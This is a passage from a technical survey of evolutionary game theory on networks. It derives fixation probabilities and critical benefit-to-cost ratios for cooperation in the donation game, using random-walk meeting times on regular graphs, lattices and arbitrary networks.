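The candidate and its partner z are one step apart. The candidate and the rival are two steps apart, through x, and the rival and z are three steps apart. Let m1, m2 and m3 be the mean meeting times of walks that start at the ends of a random path of one, two or three steps, where a path may turn back on itself. Adding up the chances of not having met over all times gives the mean meeting time, so the expected total of S is

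k u(1 − u) × [b(m3 − m1) − c m2].

The benefit helps cooperation to the extent that its provider is more closely related to the candidate than to the rival, and the cost hurts cooperation to the extent that the candidate and the rival are unrelated.

On a k-regular graph, one can find all three meeting times without knowing anything else about the graph.

1. A walk spends 1/N of its time at each site, so it returns to its starting site after N steps on average. From a neighbouring site it needs N − 1 steps. Two moving walks meet in half the time one walk needs to find a fixed site, so m1 = (N − 1)/2.
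2. Two walks on neighbouring sites wait half a time unit on average until one of them jumps. They are then at the ends of a two-step path, so m2 = m1 − 1/2 = (N − 2)/2.
3. A two-step path returns to its start with probability 1/k, in which case the walks have already met. Otherwise they again wait half a unit, and the next jump puts them at the ends of a three-step path. Allowing for the paths that turn back gives m3 = (N − 3 + N/k)/2.

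Therefore m3 − m1 = (N/k − 2)/2. Substituting this and m2 gives b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2), the same bracket that Taylor and colleagues found, but it now holds for every regular graph.

If exactly n cooperators start at random sites, the chance that two given sites hold a cooperator and a defector, in that order, is n(N − n)/(N(N − 1)), which replaces u(1 − u). Chen's formula for death-birth updating is then

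P = n/N + w × [k n(N − n) / (2N(N − 1))] × [b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)] + terms of order w².

The factor that depends on n is always positive. The threshold is therefore the same for one random cooperator as for fifty.

### One cooperator among a hundred

Let N = 100, k = 4, c = 1 and n = 1. The formula simplifies to

P = 1/100 + w × (92b − 392)/200.

For b = 5 the fixation probability has a slope of 0.34 in w, so with w = 0.001 a lone cooperator takes over with probability about 0.01034, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer. For b = 4 the slope is −0.12 and the probability is about 0.00988. The slope changes sign at b = 98/23, or about 4.26. Pair approximation gives a threshold of 4 and a slope of 0.5 for b = 5, so at this population size it overstates the effect of selection by almost half. With 1,000 sites the exact slope for b = 5 is 0.484.

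Chen also derived the formula for imitation updating. The exact threshold there is

b/c > [(k + 2)(N − 1) − k] / (N − 2k − 2),

which approaches k + 2, as Ohtsuki and colleagues had predicted. With four neighbours per site the two thresholds are:

| Sites N | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 10 | 16 | none |
| 20 | 6 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.26 | 6.56 |
| 1,000 | 4.02 | 6.05 |

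"None" means that selection opposes cooperation however large b is. For any b/c above k, selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating on every k-regular graph that is large enough. With b/c = 5 and k = 4, the graph needs at least 33 sites.

### The complete graph

On a complete graph every site has N − 1 neighbours, so N/k − 2 becomes N/(N − 1) − 2, which is negative for N of at least 3. A larger benefit therefore lowers a lone cooperator's fixation probability, as in the earlier formula for a well-mixed population.

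The sign is negative because the candidate's partner z may be the rival but can never be the candidate, since nobody plays against itself. All pairs of different sites on a complete graph are equally related, so the benefit comes slightly more often from a relative of the rival than from a relative of the candidate.

Even on a graph that is not complete, the benefit can lower a lone cooperator's chance of fixation. If each site has k neighbours in a population of N, the benefit has no first-order effect on that chance when k = N/2 and reduces it when k is larger. In a small, densely connected group, the same few individuals are both partners and competitors.

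### The starting arrangement

Under neutral drift on a regular graph, the arrangement of the cooperators does not affect their fixation probability. Chen's formula averages over random arrangements, so it does not show whether a cluster does better than scattered individuals under selection. In 2016 Chen, Alex McAvoy and Martin Nowak answered this question in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, which gives the first-order effect of selection for each arrangement.

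It depends on the share of cooperators, p = n/N, and two local frequencies in the starting configuration:

- D1 is the chance that a random site holds a cooperator and a random neighbour of that site holds a defector.
- D2 is the chance that, of two neighbours of a random site, drawn independently, the first is a cooperator and the second a defector.

The derivation adds up these frequencies over the whole neutral process. On average p(1 − p) shrinks at the rate 2D1/N, and it ends at zero, so the expected total of D1 over time is Np(1 − p)/2 from any arrangement. For pairs of sites two and three steps apart, the totals differ from this only by terms that involve the starting values of D1 and D2. The result is

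P = n/N + (w/2) × {b[Np(1 − p) − kD1 − kD2] − ck[Np(1 − p) − D1]} + terms of order w².

(The printed formula has D1 twice in the first bracket. The critical ratio that the paper derives from it has D1 and D2, which is correct.) Selection raises the fixation probability above n/N if b/c is greater than

k[Np(1 − p) − D1] / [Np(1 − p) − kD1 − kD2].

If the denominator is zero or negative, no b/c is high enough. For a lone cooperator, D1 is 1/N and D2 is (k − 1)/(kN) whichever site it occupies, and the formula reduces to the threshold above. So a lone cooperator's site can affect its fixation probability only at order w² or higher, even on a regular graph with no symmetry.

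The 2016 paper gives an example with nine sites and four neighbours per site. A lone cooperator there has a critical ratio of 28, but from one arrangement of several cooperators selection opposes cooperation at every b/c. The 3 × 3 torus, which also has nine sites with four neighbours each, behaves in the same way:

| Cooperators on a 3 × 3 torus | Neutral chance | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/9 | 28 |
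| Two neighbours | 2/9 | 20 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 2/9 | 48 |
| Three in one row | 1/3 | 14.7 |
| Three, no two in the same row or column | 1/3 | none |

In the last case, all neighbours of a cooperator are defectors, so D1 is 1/3 and D2 is 1/6. The bracket that multiplies b is 2 − 4/3 − 2/3 = 0. For two cooperators, half of the possible pairs are neighbours. Averaging the first-order effect over all pairs gives 28 again, as Chen's formula for random placement requires.

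In another example from the paper, selection opposes a lone cooperator at every b/c, but a configuration with several cooperators has a critical ratio of 42. The same values occur on a ring of eight sites, each linked to the two nearest sites on either side. Each site has four neighbours, half the population size, so b has no effect on a lone cooperator's chance of fixation. Two cooperators side by side have a critical ratio of 42. Two cooperators two places apart are still neighbours, but their critical ratio is 84 because they share one neighbour instead of two.

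For any two neighbouring cooperators with T common neighbours, the critical ratio is

k(N − 3 + 1/k) / (N − 2k + T/k).

(The paper prints −1/k in the numerator, but its general formula gives +1/k.) If N is greater than 2k, this ratio is lower than the ratio for a lone cooperator. Triangles lower the threshold for a pair but do not affect a lone cooperator's threshold.

Scattering cooperators raises the threshold instead. If all cooperators are at least three steps apart, n of them have the same threshold as one cooperator in a population with n − 1 fewer sites, so each additional cooperator raises it. On the Frucht graph, which has twelve sites, three neighbours per site and no symmetry, the threshold is 5 for a lone cooperator, 6 for three that are three steps apart, and about 3.64 for the arrangement with the lowest threshold, which has five cooperators.

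Richter (2018), in *Fixation properties of multiple cooperator configurations on regular graphs*, compared the Frucht graph with five other graphs of the same size and degree. The arrangements most favourable to cooperation tended to be those with the shortest average distance between cooperators. Three cooperators on a triangle, for example, have a threshold of 3.9. Two arrangements of four cooperators can have the same average distance but different thresholds, so distance is only part of the explanation. The most favourable arrangements are also rare. Of the 924 arrangements of six cooperators on the Frucht graph, only 6 have the lowest threshold.

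These differences are small compared with the effect of the number of cooperators. On the 3 × 3 torus with b = 20, c = 1 and w = 0.001, three cooperators in a row take over with probability 0.3347 to first order, while three with no two in the same row or column take over with probability 0.3300. Adding a third cooperator raises the neutral probability by 1/9, or 0.111, whatever its position.

The differences between thresholds also vanish as the graph grows. For any arrangement on a k-regular graph with more than 4k² + 1 sites, the critical ratio differs from k by at most

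k(2k + 1) / (√(N − 1) − 2k).

With four neighbours and 10,000 sites, this is 0.39, so every threshold lies between 3.6 and 4.4. Placing cooperators well can therefore change the direction of selection on a small network, but hardly on a large one. The threshold for one arrangement is easy to compute by counting pairs of nearby sites. Finding the best arrangement is much harder because there are 2^N of them, and the 2016 paper leaves open whether a fast method exists.

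### Birth-death updating from any arrangement

Under birth-death updating, the first-order formula on a regular graph is

P = n/N − (wk/2) × [bD1 + cNp(1 − p)] + terms of order w².

Both terms in the bracket are positive in every mixed configuration, so weak selection lowers the cooperators' chance of fixation from every starting arrangement and at every b/c. Over the whole process, almost all of the benefit cancels between the competitors, as in the pair approximation, leaving the term bD1, which depends only on the starting arrangement. A compact cluster has fewer links to defectors and so a smaller D1, but clustering does not reduce the cost term. For a lone cooperator, the bracket is [b + c(N − 1)]/N. Taylor and colleagues had found the same combination of b and c for their symmetric graphs, and noted that it also holds in a population without a network.

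### Other games

In the donation game, the first-order effect involves only pairs of sites, because switching from defection to cooperation changes a player's payoff by the same amount, −c, whatever its partner does. With general payoffs, the effect also involves triples of sites, and regularity does not determine the meeting times of three random walks.

The triples cancel if one compares two starting configurations. With payoffs R and S for A, and T and P for B, as before, start A from some arrangement, and compare its chance of taking over with that of B when all the types are swapped. To first order, A has the better chance if

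σ(R − P) > T − S,

where σ is a number that depends only on the graph and the arrangement. For death-birth updating, it is linked to the critical ratio of the donation game by σ = (ratio + 1)/(ratio − 1). For a lone newcomer among 100 sites with four neighbours each, σ is 1.61. This criterion differs from a comparison with n/N. In a general game, A can do better than B from the swapped start while both do worse than neutral types, or both do better.

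McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, extended the expansion to any fixed population structure and any starting arrangement. If the graph is not regular, N and k alone no longer determine the meeting times, which must be found by solving a system of linear equations. The number of equations grows like N² for the donation game and like N³ for general two-strategy games.

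## Weak selection on large lattices, 2013 to 2018

The first-order formulas hold for a fixed graph as w shrinks to zero, so they do not cover a small fixed w in a very large population. *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations* (Cox, Durrett and Perkins, 2013) concerns a small fixed w on an infinite lattice of three or more dimensions.

### Fast copying and slow selection

Under death-birth updating, each site copies a neighbour about once per unit of time, and payoffs change the odds of copying each neighbour by an amount of order w. Payoffs therefore take a time of about 1/w to change the share of cooperators noticeably. An ancestral walk covers a distance of about 1/√w in that time. For w = 0.0001, the time is about 10,000 units and the distance is about 100 sites.

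The types around any given site settle into a voter equilibrium much sooner than that. The density of this equilibrium is the current share of cooperators in the region, which changes slowly. Let u be this local density. Copying spreads types from place to place and evens out u, much as heat spreads through a metal. Selection changes u at rate w f(u), where f(u) is the effect of payoffs averaged over the voter equilibrium with density u. If sites copy their nearest neighbours in d dimensions, then

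∂u/∂t = (1/2d) Δu + w f(u).

The Laplacian Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in the d directions. It is positive where the surroundings have more cooperators than the point. This is a reaction-diffusion equation, and f is the reaction term.

Measuring time in units of 1/w and distance in units of 1/√w removes w from the equation. Cox, Durrett and Perkins proved that the rescaled process converges to the solution u as w tends to zero. In this limit, the types near any point have the same joint distribution as in the voter equilibrium with density equal to u at that point, and types at widely separated points are independent.

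### The threshold from non-meeting probabilities

In the donation game, f(u) is the average of the expression that Chen used on finite graphs for a candidate y, a rival y′ and the candidate's partner z, with s equal to 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector:

k × [b s(z) − c s(y)] × [s(y) − s(y′)].

On a finite graph, adding this up over the whole neutral process gave mean meeting times. Averaging it over a voter equilibrium gives probabilities of never meeting. Let p1, p2 and p3 be these probabilities for walks that start at the ends of a random path of one, two or three steps. Then

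f(u) = k u(1 − u) × [b(p3 − p1) − c p2].

On the cubic lattice, p1 and p2 both equal 0.66. Write g for this common value. To find p3, start two walks on neighbouring sites and follow the difference between their positions. After two jumps, the difference has the same distribution as the end of a three-step path, so p3 is the chance that it avoids zero from the second jump onwards. Either it never hits zero at all, which has probability g, or it hits zero on the first jump, with probability 1/k, and never returns after leaving, again with probability g. Hence p3 = g(1 + 1/k), or 0.77 on the cubic lattice, and

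f(u) = g(b − ck) u(1 − u).

Under death-birth updating, selection raises the density of cooperators, u, at every value between 0 and 1 if b/c > k, and lowers it if b/c < k. The factor g affects only how fast the density changes. Pair approximation gave the same expression with 0.8 in place of 0.66. Under birth-death updating, f(u) = −ckg u(1 − u), which does not depend on b.

Durrett also covers lattices on which a site copies some neighbours more often than others and weights its payoffs in the same way. The threshold becomes b/c > κ, where κ, the effective number of neighbours, is one divided by the chance that two random steps lead back to the start. If all k neighbours are equally likely, κ equals k. If a site on the cubic lattice instead chooses one of its 6 nearest neighbours half the time and one of its 12 next-nearest the other half, two steps return to the start with probability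 6/144 + 12/576 = 1/16, so κ is 16 although the site has 18 neighbours.

### Taking over an infinite lattice

On an infinite lattice, one type may never hold every site, so takeover is defined on finite regions. Cooperators take over if, from any start with infinitely many of them, every finite cube eventually contains only cooperators and stays that way, with probability 1. Defectors may still survive outside the cube at any time. In three or more dimensions, neither type takes over under neutral drift, since an equilibrium exists for every density.

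Cox, Durrett and Perkins proved that for small enough w, cooperators take over if b/c > k and defectors take over if b/c < k. The theorem does not give a numerical bound on w, and the closer b/c is to k, the smaller w may have to be. It also does not give the probability that a lone cooperator takes over.

The limiting equation alone does not prove this, because its solution approaches 0 or 1 but never reaches it. The proof first uses the equation to show that the density of the losing type falls below a small power of w over a large region. Separate estimates for the random walks show that, at such low densities, the few survivors in a block soon die out with high probability. A comparison with a percolation model then shows that the region without the losing type grows at a steady speed.

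R. A. Fisher studied this reaction-diffusion equation in 1937 to describe the spread of an advantageous gene. Fronts in the equation advance at a speed of 2 × √(diffusion constant × growth rate). On the cubic lattice with b = 9, c = 1 and w = 0.0001, the diffusion constant is 1/6 and the growth rate is 0.0002, so a front of cooperators moves about one site every 87 time units.

### Games in which each type does better when common

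With the general payoffs R and S for A, and T and P for B, the reaction term is

f(u) = k u(1 − u) × {[S − P + (T − P)/k] g + (R − S − T + P)(q2 + u q3)}.

q3 is the probability that the walks of the rival, the candidate and the candidate's partner never meet, and q2 is the probability that the candidate's and partner's walks merge but never meet the rival's. In the simulations in Durrett's paper, q3 is between 0.34 and 0.35 on the cubic lattice. Since 2q2 + q3 = g(1 + 1/k), q2 is about 0.21.

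The reaction term is a cubic with zeros at 0 and 1, and it may have a third zero, ū, between them. If selection pushes u towards ū, the two types coexist when w is small. If it pushes u away from ū, each type does better when it is common. On the infinite lattice, the front between the types then moves so that A takes over if ū is below one half and B takes over if it is above.

At u = 1/2 the three-walk probabilities drop out, and f(1/2) is positive under a condition of the same form as on finite graphs,

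σ(R − P) > T − S, with σ = (κ + 1)/(κ − 1).

For example, let A be tit-for-tat and B the strategy that always defects, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 per round as before. If the game lasts m rounds on average, the condition is 2σm > 5. On the cubic lattice σ is 7/5, so tit-for-tat takes over if m is above 1.79. In a well-mixed population, ū falls below one half only if m is above 2.5.

### Three regimes on a torus

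On a finite torus, the outcome depends on how the timescale of selection, 1/w, compares with the neutral model's mixing time, of order L², and its meeting time, of order N. Cox and Durrett obtained the following limits for d ≥ 3.

| Selection strength w | For L = 100, d = 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Far above N^(−2/d) | Far above 10⁻⁴ | Reaction-diffusion equation |
| Far below N^(−2/d), far above 1/N | Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ | Ordinary differential equation |
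| Far below 1/N | Far below 10⁻⁶ | Neutral drift |

In the top row, selection acts before types can spread across the torus, so different regions can have different densities and fronts can form. In the middle row, the density evens out across the torus before selection changes it much. The share of A then follows du/dt = w f(u), with the same f as before. The population still does not behave like a well-mixed one, because neighbours are related as in the voter equilibrium.

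On the cubic lattice, tit-for-tat with 1.9 rounds has a ū of about 0.18. In the middle regime, it wins only if its starting share exceeds ū. In the top regime, it can spread across the torus as a front even from a lower overall share, if it is already common in a region several times 1/√w across.

If a game has a stable mixture, one type must still eventually take over a finite torus. However, Cox and Durrett showed that in the top regime the mixture lasts for a time that grows at least exponentially with (L√w)^d, the number of cubes of side 1/√w that fit into the torus. The fixation probability is still defined in this case, but fixation would hardly ever be observed.

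The borders between regimes are accurate only to an order of magnitude. On a cubic torus of side 100, the relaxation time of a walk is about 1,500 time units and the mean meeting time is 758,000, compared with rough estimates of 10,000 and one million. At this size the middle regime covers only a factor of about 100 in w, so the differential equation is a rough guide even at the centre of that regime.

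For three or more strategies, the regime can change the criterion itself. Corina Tarnita and co-authors had derived a condition, linear in the payoffs, for a strategy to be more common than average under mutation. Durrett found a quadratic condition for a class of three-strategy games on the infinite lattice. Cox and Durrett recovered the linear condition in the middle regime, with a mutation rate that is small but much larger than w, and concluded that the two conditions apply to different strengths of selection.

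### Selection of order 1/N

At the border between the two lower rows, selection and drift are equally strong. Chen analysed this case in 2017 for large networks on which the neutral share follows the Wright-Fisher diffusion. His analysis requires every site's share of the stationary distribution to be comparable to 1/N and nearly all sites to have the same local surroundings. His worked example is the random regular graph, but tori also meet these conditions.

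Let w be a fixed multiple of 1/N, and define

S = N w (b − ck).

With time in units of the mean meeting time, the share y of cooperators in the donation game converges to a diffusion with variance rate y(1 − y) and mean rate of change (S/2) y(1 − y). The second term follows from the reaction term. In one mean meeting time, N/(2g), selection changes the share by w g(b − ck) y(1 − y) × N/(2g), and g cancels. (Chen averages payoffs over neighbours instead of adding them, which divides S by k.)

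Kimura's equation for the fixation probability becomes P″ + S P′ = 0. With P(0) = 0 and P(1) = 1, the solution is

P(y) = (1 − e^(−Sy)) / (1 − e^(−S)).

As w tends to zero, the numerator approaches Sy and the denominator approaches S, so P(y) approaches y, the neutral fixation probability. The next term is (S/2) y(1 − y), which matches the correction from pair approximation and, for large N, from the exact first-order formula.

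The table applies the formula to a cubic torus of a million sites with b = 9 and c = 1, where cooperators start with 1 per cent of the sites.

| w | S | Fixation probability | First-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 | 0.0116 | 0.0115 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 0.0311 | 0.0249 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 0.259 | 0.159 |

For b = 3 and w = 10⁻⁶, the fixation probability is 0.0016. The first-order approximation gives the direction of the effect correctly, but its value is −0.005, which is impossible for a probability.

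Chen proved that the path of the share converges for every fixed multiple of 1/N, but proved convergence of the fixation probability only for small enough multiples. The last row of the table is therefore an extrapolation, though a separate estimate supports it. When cooperators are rare, their number grows at rate wg(b − ck) per cooperator, with variance 2g per cooperator. If their families grow independently at these rates, the descendants of one founder survive with probability of about w(b − ck). For S = 30, this is 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty times the neutral probability, and the diffusion formula gives the same value at y = 1/N.

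### How weak selection must be

Many results on cooperation use the sign of the first-order term to decide whether selection raises or lowers a fixation probability. Chen proved that under mild conditions this test gives the right direction for every w up to a constant times 1/N. This holds for any two-strategy payoffs, provided the first-order term is not vanishingly small. The constant depends on the payoffs, and the theorem does not give its value. In the donation game on a regular graph, the result holds for a lone cooperator at a random site if b/c differs from k. As in the neutral case, the diffusion limit does not cover a lone cooperator.

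The proof compares the probability of each possible history under the game with its probability under the voter model. About N copying events happen per time unit, and drift lasts for a time of order N, so a typical history contains about N² events. Each event changes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities by a random amount of order w, and over N² events the changes add up to about N × w. If w is of order 1/N, the ratio stays moderate, and neutral histories are still a good guide to histories under selection. If w is much larger, histories typical under the game are extremely rare under neutral drift.

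The test can fail for tit-for-tat with 1.9 rounds. To first order, Kimura's equation gives A an advantage from a starting share y if ū is below (1 + y)/3, which for a single newcomer is the one-third condition. Tit-for-tat has a ū of 0.18, so it passes the test from every starting share. But once w is far above 1/N on a cubic torus, the differential equation applies, and a share of 10 per cent shrinks towards zero because it is below ū. Selection of order 1/N favours tit-for-tat here because drift often carries it across this threshold, whereas stronger selection eliminates it before that can happen.

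At the other extreme, when w is far below 1/N, the first-order formula is very accurate but the effect is small. On the cubic torus with N = 10⁶, b = 9, c = 1 and w = 10⁻⁸, S is 0.03 and a lone cooperator's fixation probability is 1.5 per cent above the neutral value. A simulation would need tens of billions of runs to detect this difference reliably.

### The gap in two dimensions

The limiting equation needs a voter equilibrium in which both types are present, and none exists in two dimensions. The non-meeting probability g is zero there, so the reaction term is zero too. For small w, neighbours can still disagree over a time of 1/w, but with a probability that shrinks like 1/ln(1/w), so the rate of selection falls faster than w.

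Selection of order 1/N is easier to handle. Selection and drift slow down by the same logarithmic factor, and g cancels from the diffusion as before. A square torus meets Chen's conditions, so the fixation formula holds with S = Nw(b − 4c), again for small enough multiples of 1/N. The exact first-order formula also holds on every square torus. But in two dimensions N^(−2/d) equals 1/N, so the range of selection strengths where the ordinary differential equation applied shrinks to a logarithmic factor at most.

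The 2013 theorem does not apply to a small fixed w on the infinite square lattice, where the threshold b/c > 4 has no proof of that kind. Cox, Perkins and Mathieu Merle studied a related model of two competing plant species, in which the rates also differ from the voter model's by a small correction. They proved that in two dimensions the species can coexist for parameters close to the voter model's, although the voter model itself does not allow coexistence.

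Simulations often use two-dimensional lattices and values of w far above 1/N. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, 1/N is 0.0001, so the strength of 0.01 that looked like neutral drift was a hundred times larger. Their game had payoffs R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.7 and P = 0. With four neighbours σ is 5/3, so σ(R − P) is 1.67, almost equal to T − S at 1.7, which may partly explain why w = 0.01 looked neutral. One run at each strength is also too few to tell whether selection changed the fixation probability. At w = 0.1, where the two types persisted together, 1/w is only ten time units. The timescales of copying and selection are then too close for either the neutral process or its first-order correction to be a reliable approximation.

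## Cooperation on arbitrary networks, 2017 to 2026

On a regular graph, N and k determine the mean meeting times that decide whether weak selection favours a lone cooperator. On an irregular network, these times depend on the whole pattern of links. Allen, Lippner and colleagues showed in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016; published in *Nature* in 2017) that solving linear equations still gives the times exactly, and so obtained a threshold for cooperation on any connected undirected network. The links may differ in strength, in which case each site plays with its neighbours, and copies them at w = 0, in proportion to link strength.

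### Meeting times as linear equations

Let p_ij be the chance that a random walk at site i steps to site j. The coalescence time τ_ij is the average number of jumps that the ancestral walks from i and j make between them before they meet. It is 0 if i and j are the same site. Otherwise either walk is equally likely to jump next, so

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k (p_ik τ_jk + p_jk τ_ik) for i ≠ j.

Each pair of sites has one equation, and on a connected network the equations have exactly one solution. In the time units of the earlier sections, the two walks together make two jumps per unit, so τ_ij is twice the mean meeting time.

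The path of four sites has six pairs, and solving its six equations gives:

| Pair of sites | Coalescence time |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 15/7 = 2.14 |
| 2 and 3 | 23/7 = 3.29 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 32/7 = 4.57 |
| 1 and 4 | 39/7 = 5.57 |

The third row provides a check on the first. The walks at sites 1 and 2 meet at the next jump unless the walk at site 2 moves to site 3, which happens with probability 1/4. Their coalescence time is therefore 1 + ¼ × 32/7 = 15/7.

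### The critical ratio

The derivation follows Chen's for regular graphs under death-birth updating, but weights each site by π. Payoffs are averages over neighbours. As before, the cost term depends on pairs of sites two steps apart, and the benefit term depends on pairs one and three steps apart.

If a single cooperator starts at a random site, two sites both cooperate at time t only if their ancestral walks have met by then and the common ancestor was the newcomer. The chance of this is 1/N times the chance that the walks have met. Let t_n be the average coalescence time for the two ends of an n-step random walk whose first site is drawn from π. Summed over time, the chance that both ends cooperate falls short of the chance that one given site does by t_n/(2N) on average. The fixation probability is therefore

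P = 1/N + (w/2N) × [b(t3 − t1) − c t2] + terms of order w².

If t3 is greater than t1, selection favours a lone cooperator when b/c exceeds the critical ratio

(b/c)* = t2/(t3 − t1).

On the path of four sites, t1 is 53/21, t2 is 32/21 and t3 is 61/21. The critical ratio t2/(t3 − t1) is therefore 32/8 = 4, and the fixation probability P is 1/4 + w(b − 4c)/21.

Regular graphs provide a check. The steps behind Chen's three meeting times amount to one rule,

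t_(n+1) = t_n + N r_n − 1,

where r_n is the chance that an n-step walk ends where it began (for n up to 2, this is the same at every site). Since t0 is 0, r0 is 1, r1 is 0 and r2 is 1/k, it follows that

t1 = N − 1, t2 = N − 2, t3 = N + N/k − 3.

The critical ratio is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), the threshold already known for regular graphs.

The same times apply to a newcomer whose advantage s does not depend on its neighbours. Replacing −c by s and setting b to 0 gives P = 1/N + s t2/(2N). A network therefore strengthens weak selection, compared with a regular graph, if t2 is above N − 2. The path of four weakens it, because t2 is 1.52 and N − 2 is 2. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) expresses the condition for strengthening as an effective population size greater than N.

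### Strong ties and small islands

For a large network where no single site has much weight, the critical ratio simplifies to 1/p̄, where p_i is the chance that a neighbour chosen by site i would choose i in return, and p̄ is a weighted average of p_i over all sites. If every site has k equal links, p_i is 1/k, which recovers the rule b/c > k.

Unequal links can raise this chance. Suppose each site has one close partner, with a link of strength s, and k other neighbours with links of strength 1. In a large population, the critical ratio is

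(s + k)²/(s² + k).

If each site has one partner and three ordinary neighbours, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 4 when the partner's link is as strong as the others, 3 when it is three times as strong, and 1.64 when it is ten times as strong. Even a complete graph of N sites can support cooperation if each site has a partner whose link is more than √N + 2 times as strong as any other, which is 12 times for 100 sites.

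Islands produce a similar effect. For 100 sites divided equally among islands that rarely exchange offspring, the formula of Allen and colleagues gives:

| Number of islands | Sites per island | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2,401 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 25 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |

With two sites per island, a mixed pair becomes uniform as soon as one member dies, because the other almost always fills the vacancy whatever its payoff. Selection matters only in the rare contests between a member of a pair and an outsider. A member of a cooperating pair has payoff b − c and a member of a defecting pair has 0, so selection favors cooperation whenever b > c. On a large island, cooperators mostly compete with individuals who have received the same benefits.

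### Negative and infinite ratios

If t3 is less than t1, the critical ratio is negative. Benefits to neighbours then help a cooperator's competitors more than the cooperator, so selection opposes cooperation however large b is. Selection can instead favour spite, which means harming neighbours at a cost to oneself. In the formula, b is then negative, and the harm per unit of cost must exceed the ratio's absolute value. On a complete graph with 100 sites the ratio is −99, so selection favours spite only if the harm is more than 99 times the cost.

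If t3 equals t1, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is infinite and selection opposes both cooperation and spite. This happens on stars and other complete bipartite graphs, because a three-step random walk on them has the same distribution of endpoints as a one-step walk.

Linking the hubs of two stars can make cooperation possible. If each star has n leaves, the critical ratio is 2.67 for n = 10 and approaches 5/2 as n grows. (For n = 1 the two stars form the path of four, where the critical ratio is again 4.) Suppose one star holds only cooperators and the other only defectors. If the defecting hub dies, its leaves, with payoff 0, compete for the empty site with the cooperating hub, whose payoff is close to b − c. If the cooperating hub dies, its leaves, with payoff b − c, compete with the defecting hub, whose payoff is close to 0. Cooperators have the advantage in both contests whenever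 b is greater than c. The critical ratio is above 1 because selection opposes cooperators while a star is still mixed.

### A survey of networks

Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million networks of 100 to 150 sites, generated by ten random-graph models. It was positive for 71 per cent of them, and every positive ratio exceeded the network's average degree. Cooperation became harder, and eventually impossible, as the average degree rose, but networks with the same average degree could have very different ratios.

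They also computed the ratio for every connected network of up to seven sites:

| Sites | Networks | Positive | Negative | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 65 | 4 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 450 | 3 |

Some of the six-site networks have the same list of degrees but different critical ratios, so no formula based on degrees alone can be exact. The critical ratio can also be lower than the average degree. If the hubs of many large stars are all linked to one another, the critical ratio approaches 3/2 while the average degree is 2.

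Three of the networks came from data on people:

| Network | Sites | Average degree | Critical ratio | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 | 3.5 hours |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 25 minutes |
| Co-authors in one field of physics | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 23 hours |

These ratios assume that people play with the contacts recorded in the data and copy only them. The choice of links can change the conclusion. For zebras and wild asses, for example, networks that include every recorded association are dense and behave like well-mixed populations. Networks weighted towards preferred companions can support cooperation.

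### From any starting configuration

The critical ratio above is for one cooperator at a random site. For other starting configurations, one can use the expansion of McAvoy and Allen. With M as the total π of the initial cooperators, it is

P = M + w × Σ_x T(x) D(x) + terms of order w².

The sum runs over all mixed configurations x. The neutral sojourn time T(x) is the average number of steps that the neutral process spends in x when it starts from the given configuration. D(x) is the expected change in the π-weighted share due to selection, per step in x and per unit of w.

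In the donation game, D(x) is a sum of terms that each involve at most two sites, so one needs only the total time that each pair of sites spends as cooperators, not a list of all 2^N − 2 mixed configurations. These totals satisfy linear equations like those for τ_ij, except that the constant term depends on M and on whether both sites start as cooperators.

For the path of four sites, the expansion gives:

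| Cooperators start at | Neutral probability | First-order effect of selection | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An end | 1/6 | w(b − 4c)/24 | 4 |
| A middle site | 1/3 | 3w(b − 4c)/56 | 4 |
| Sites 1 and 2 | 1/2 | w(b/8 − c/3) | 2.7 |
| Both ends | 1/3 | w(b/56 − 5c/21) | 13.3 |
| Both middle sites | 2/3 | w(b/56 − 5c/21) | 13.3 |

The effect of selection is the fixation probability minus the neutral probability for the same starting site. With w = 0.01, b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator at a middle site takes over with probability 0.3328, which is well above 1/4 but below the neutral 0.3333, so selection opposes it. With b = 5, a cooperator at an end takes over with probability 0.1671, which is below 1/4 but above the neutral 0.1667, so selection favours it. Comparing with 1/N would give the wrong direction of selection in both cases, because the starting site affects the outcome far more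 than selection does. The value 1/N is the right baseline only if a lone newcomer is equally likely to start at any site, or if π is the same everywhere.

The same problem arises when cooperators and defectors first appear in different places. Suppose new cooperators on the path of four always arise at a middle site and new defectors at an end. If mutations are rare, the population is nearly always uniform. Under neutral drift it consists of cooperators two thirds of the time, because a new cooperator is twice as likely as a new defector to take over. McAvoy and Allen therefore say that selection favours cooperation if it raises the share of time the population is all cooperators above its neutral value, here two thirds.

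They also warn against ranking networks by critical ratio alone. In their example of two 50-site networks with b = 10 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation on both, but it raises a lone cooperator's fixation probability more on the network with the higher critical ratio. The critical ratio is the value of b/c at which the effect of selection changes sign. The size of the effect depends on b(t3 − t1) − c t2, or on the corresponding expression if payoffs are summed instead of averaged.

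Other update rules require different walks. Under birth-death updating, the ancestral walks leave some sites faster than others. Allen and colleagues used the meeting times of such walks in their 2021 calculations for ten-site networks.

### Social comparison and changing games, 2026

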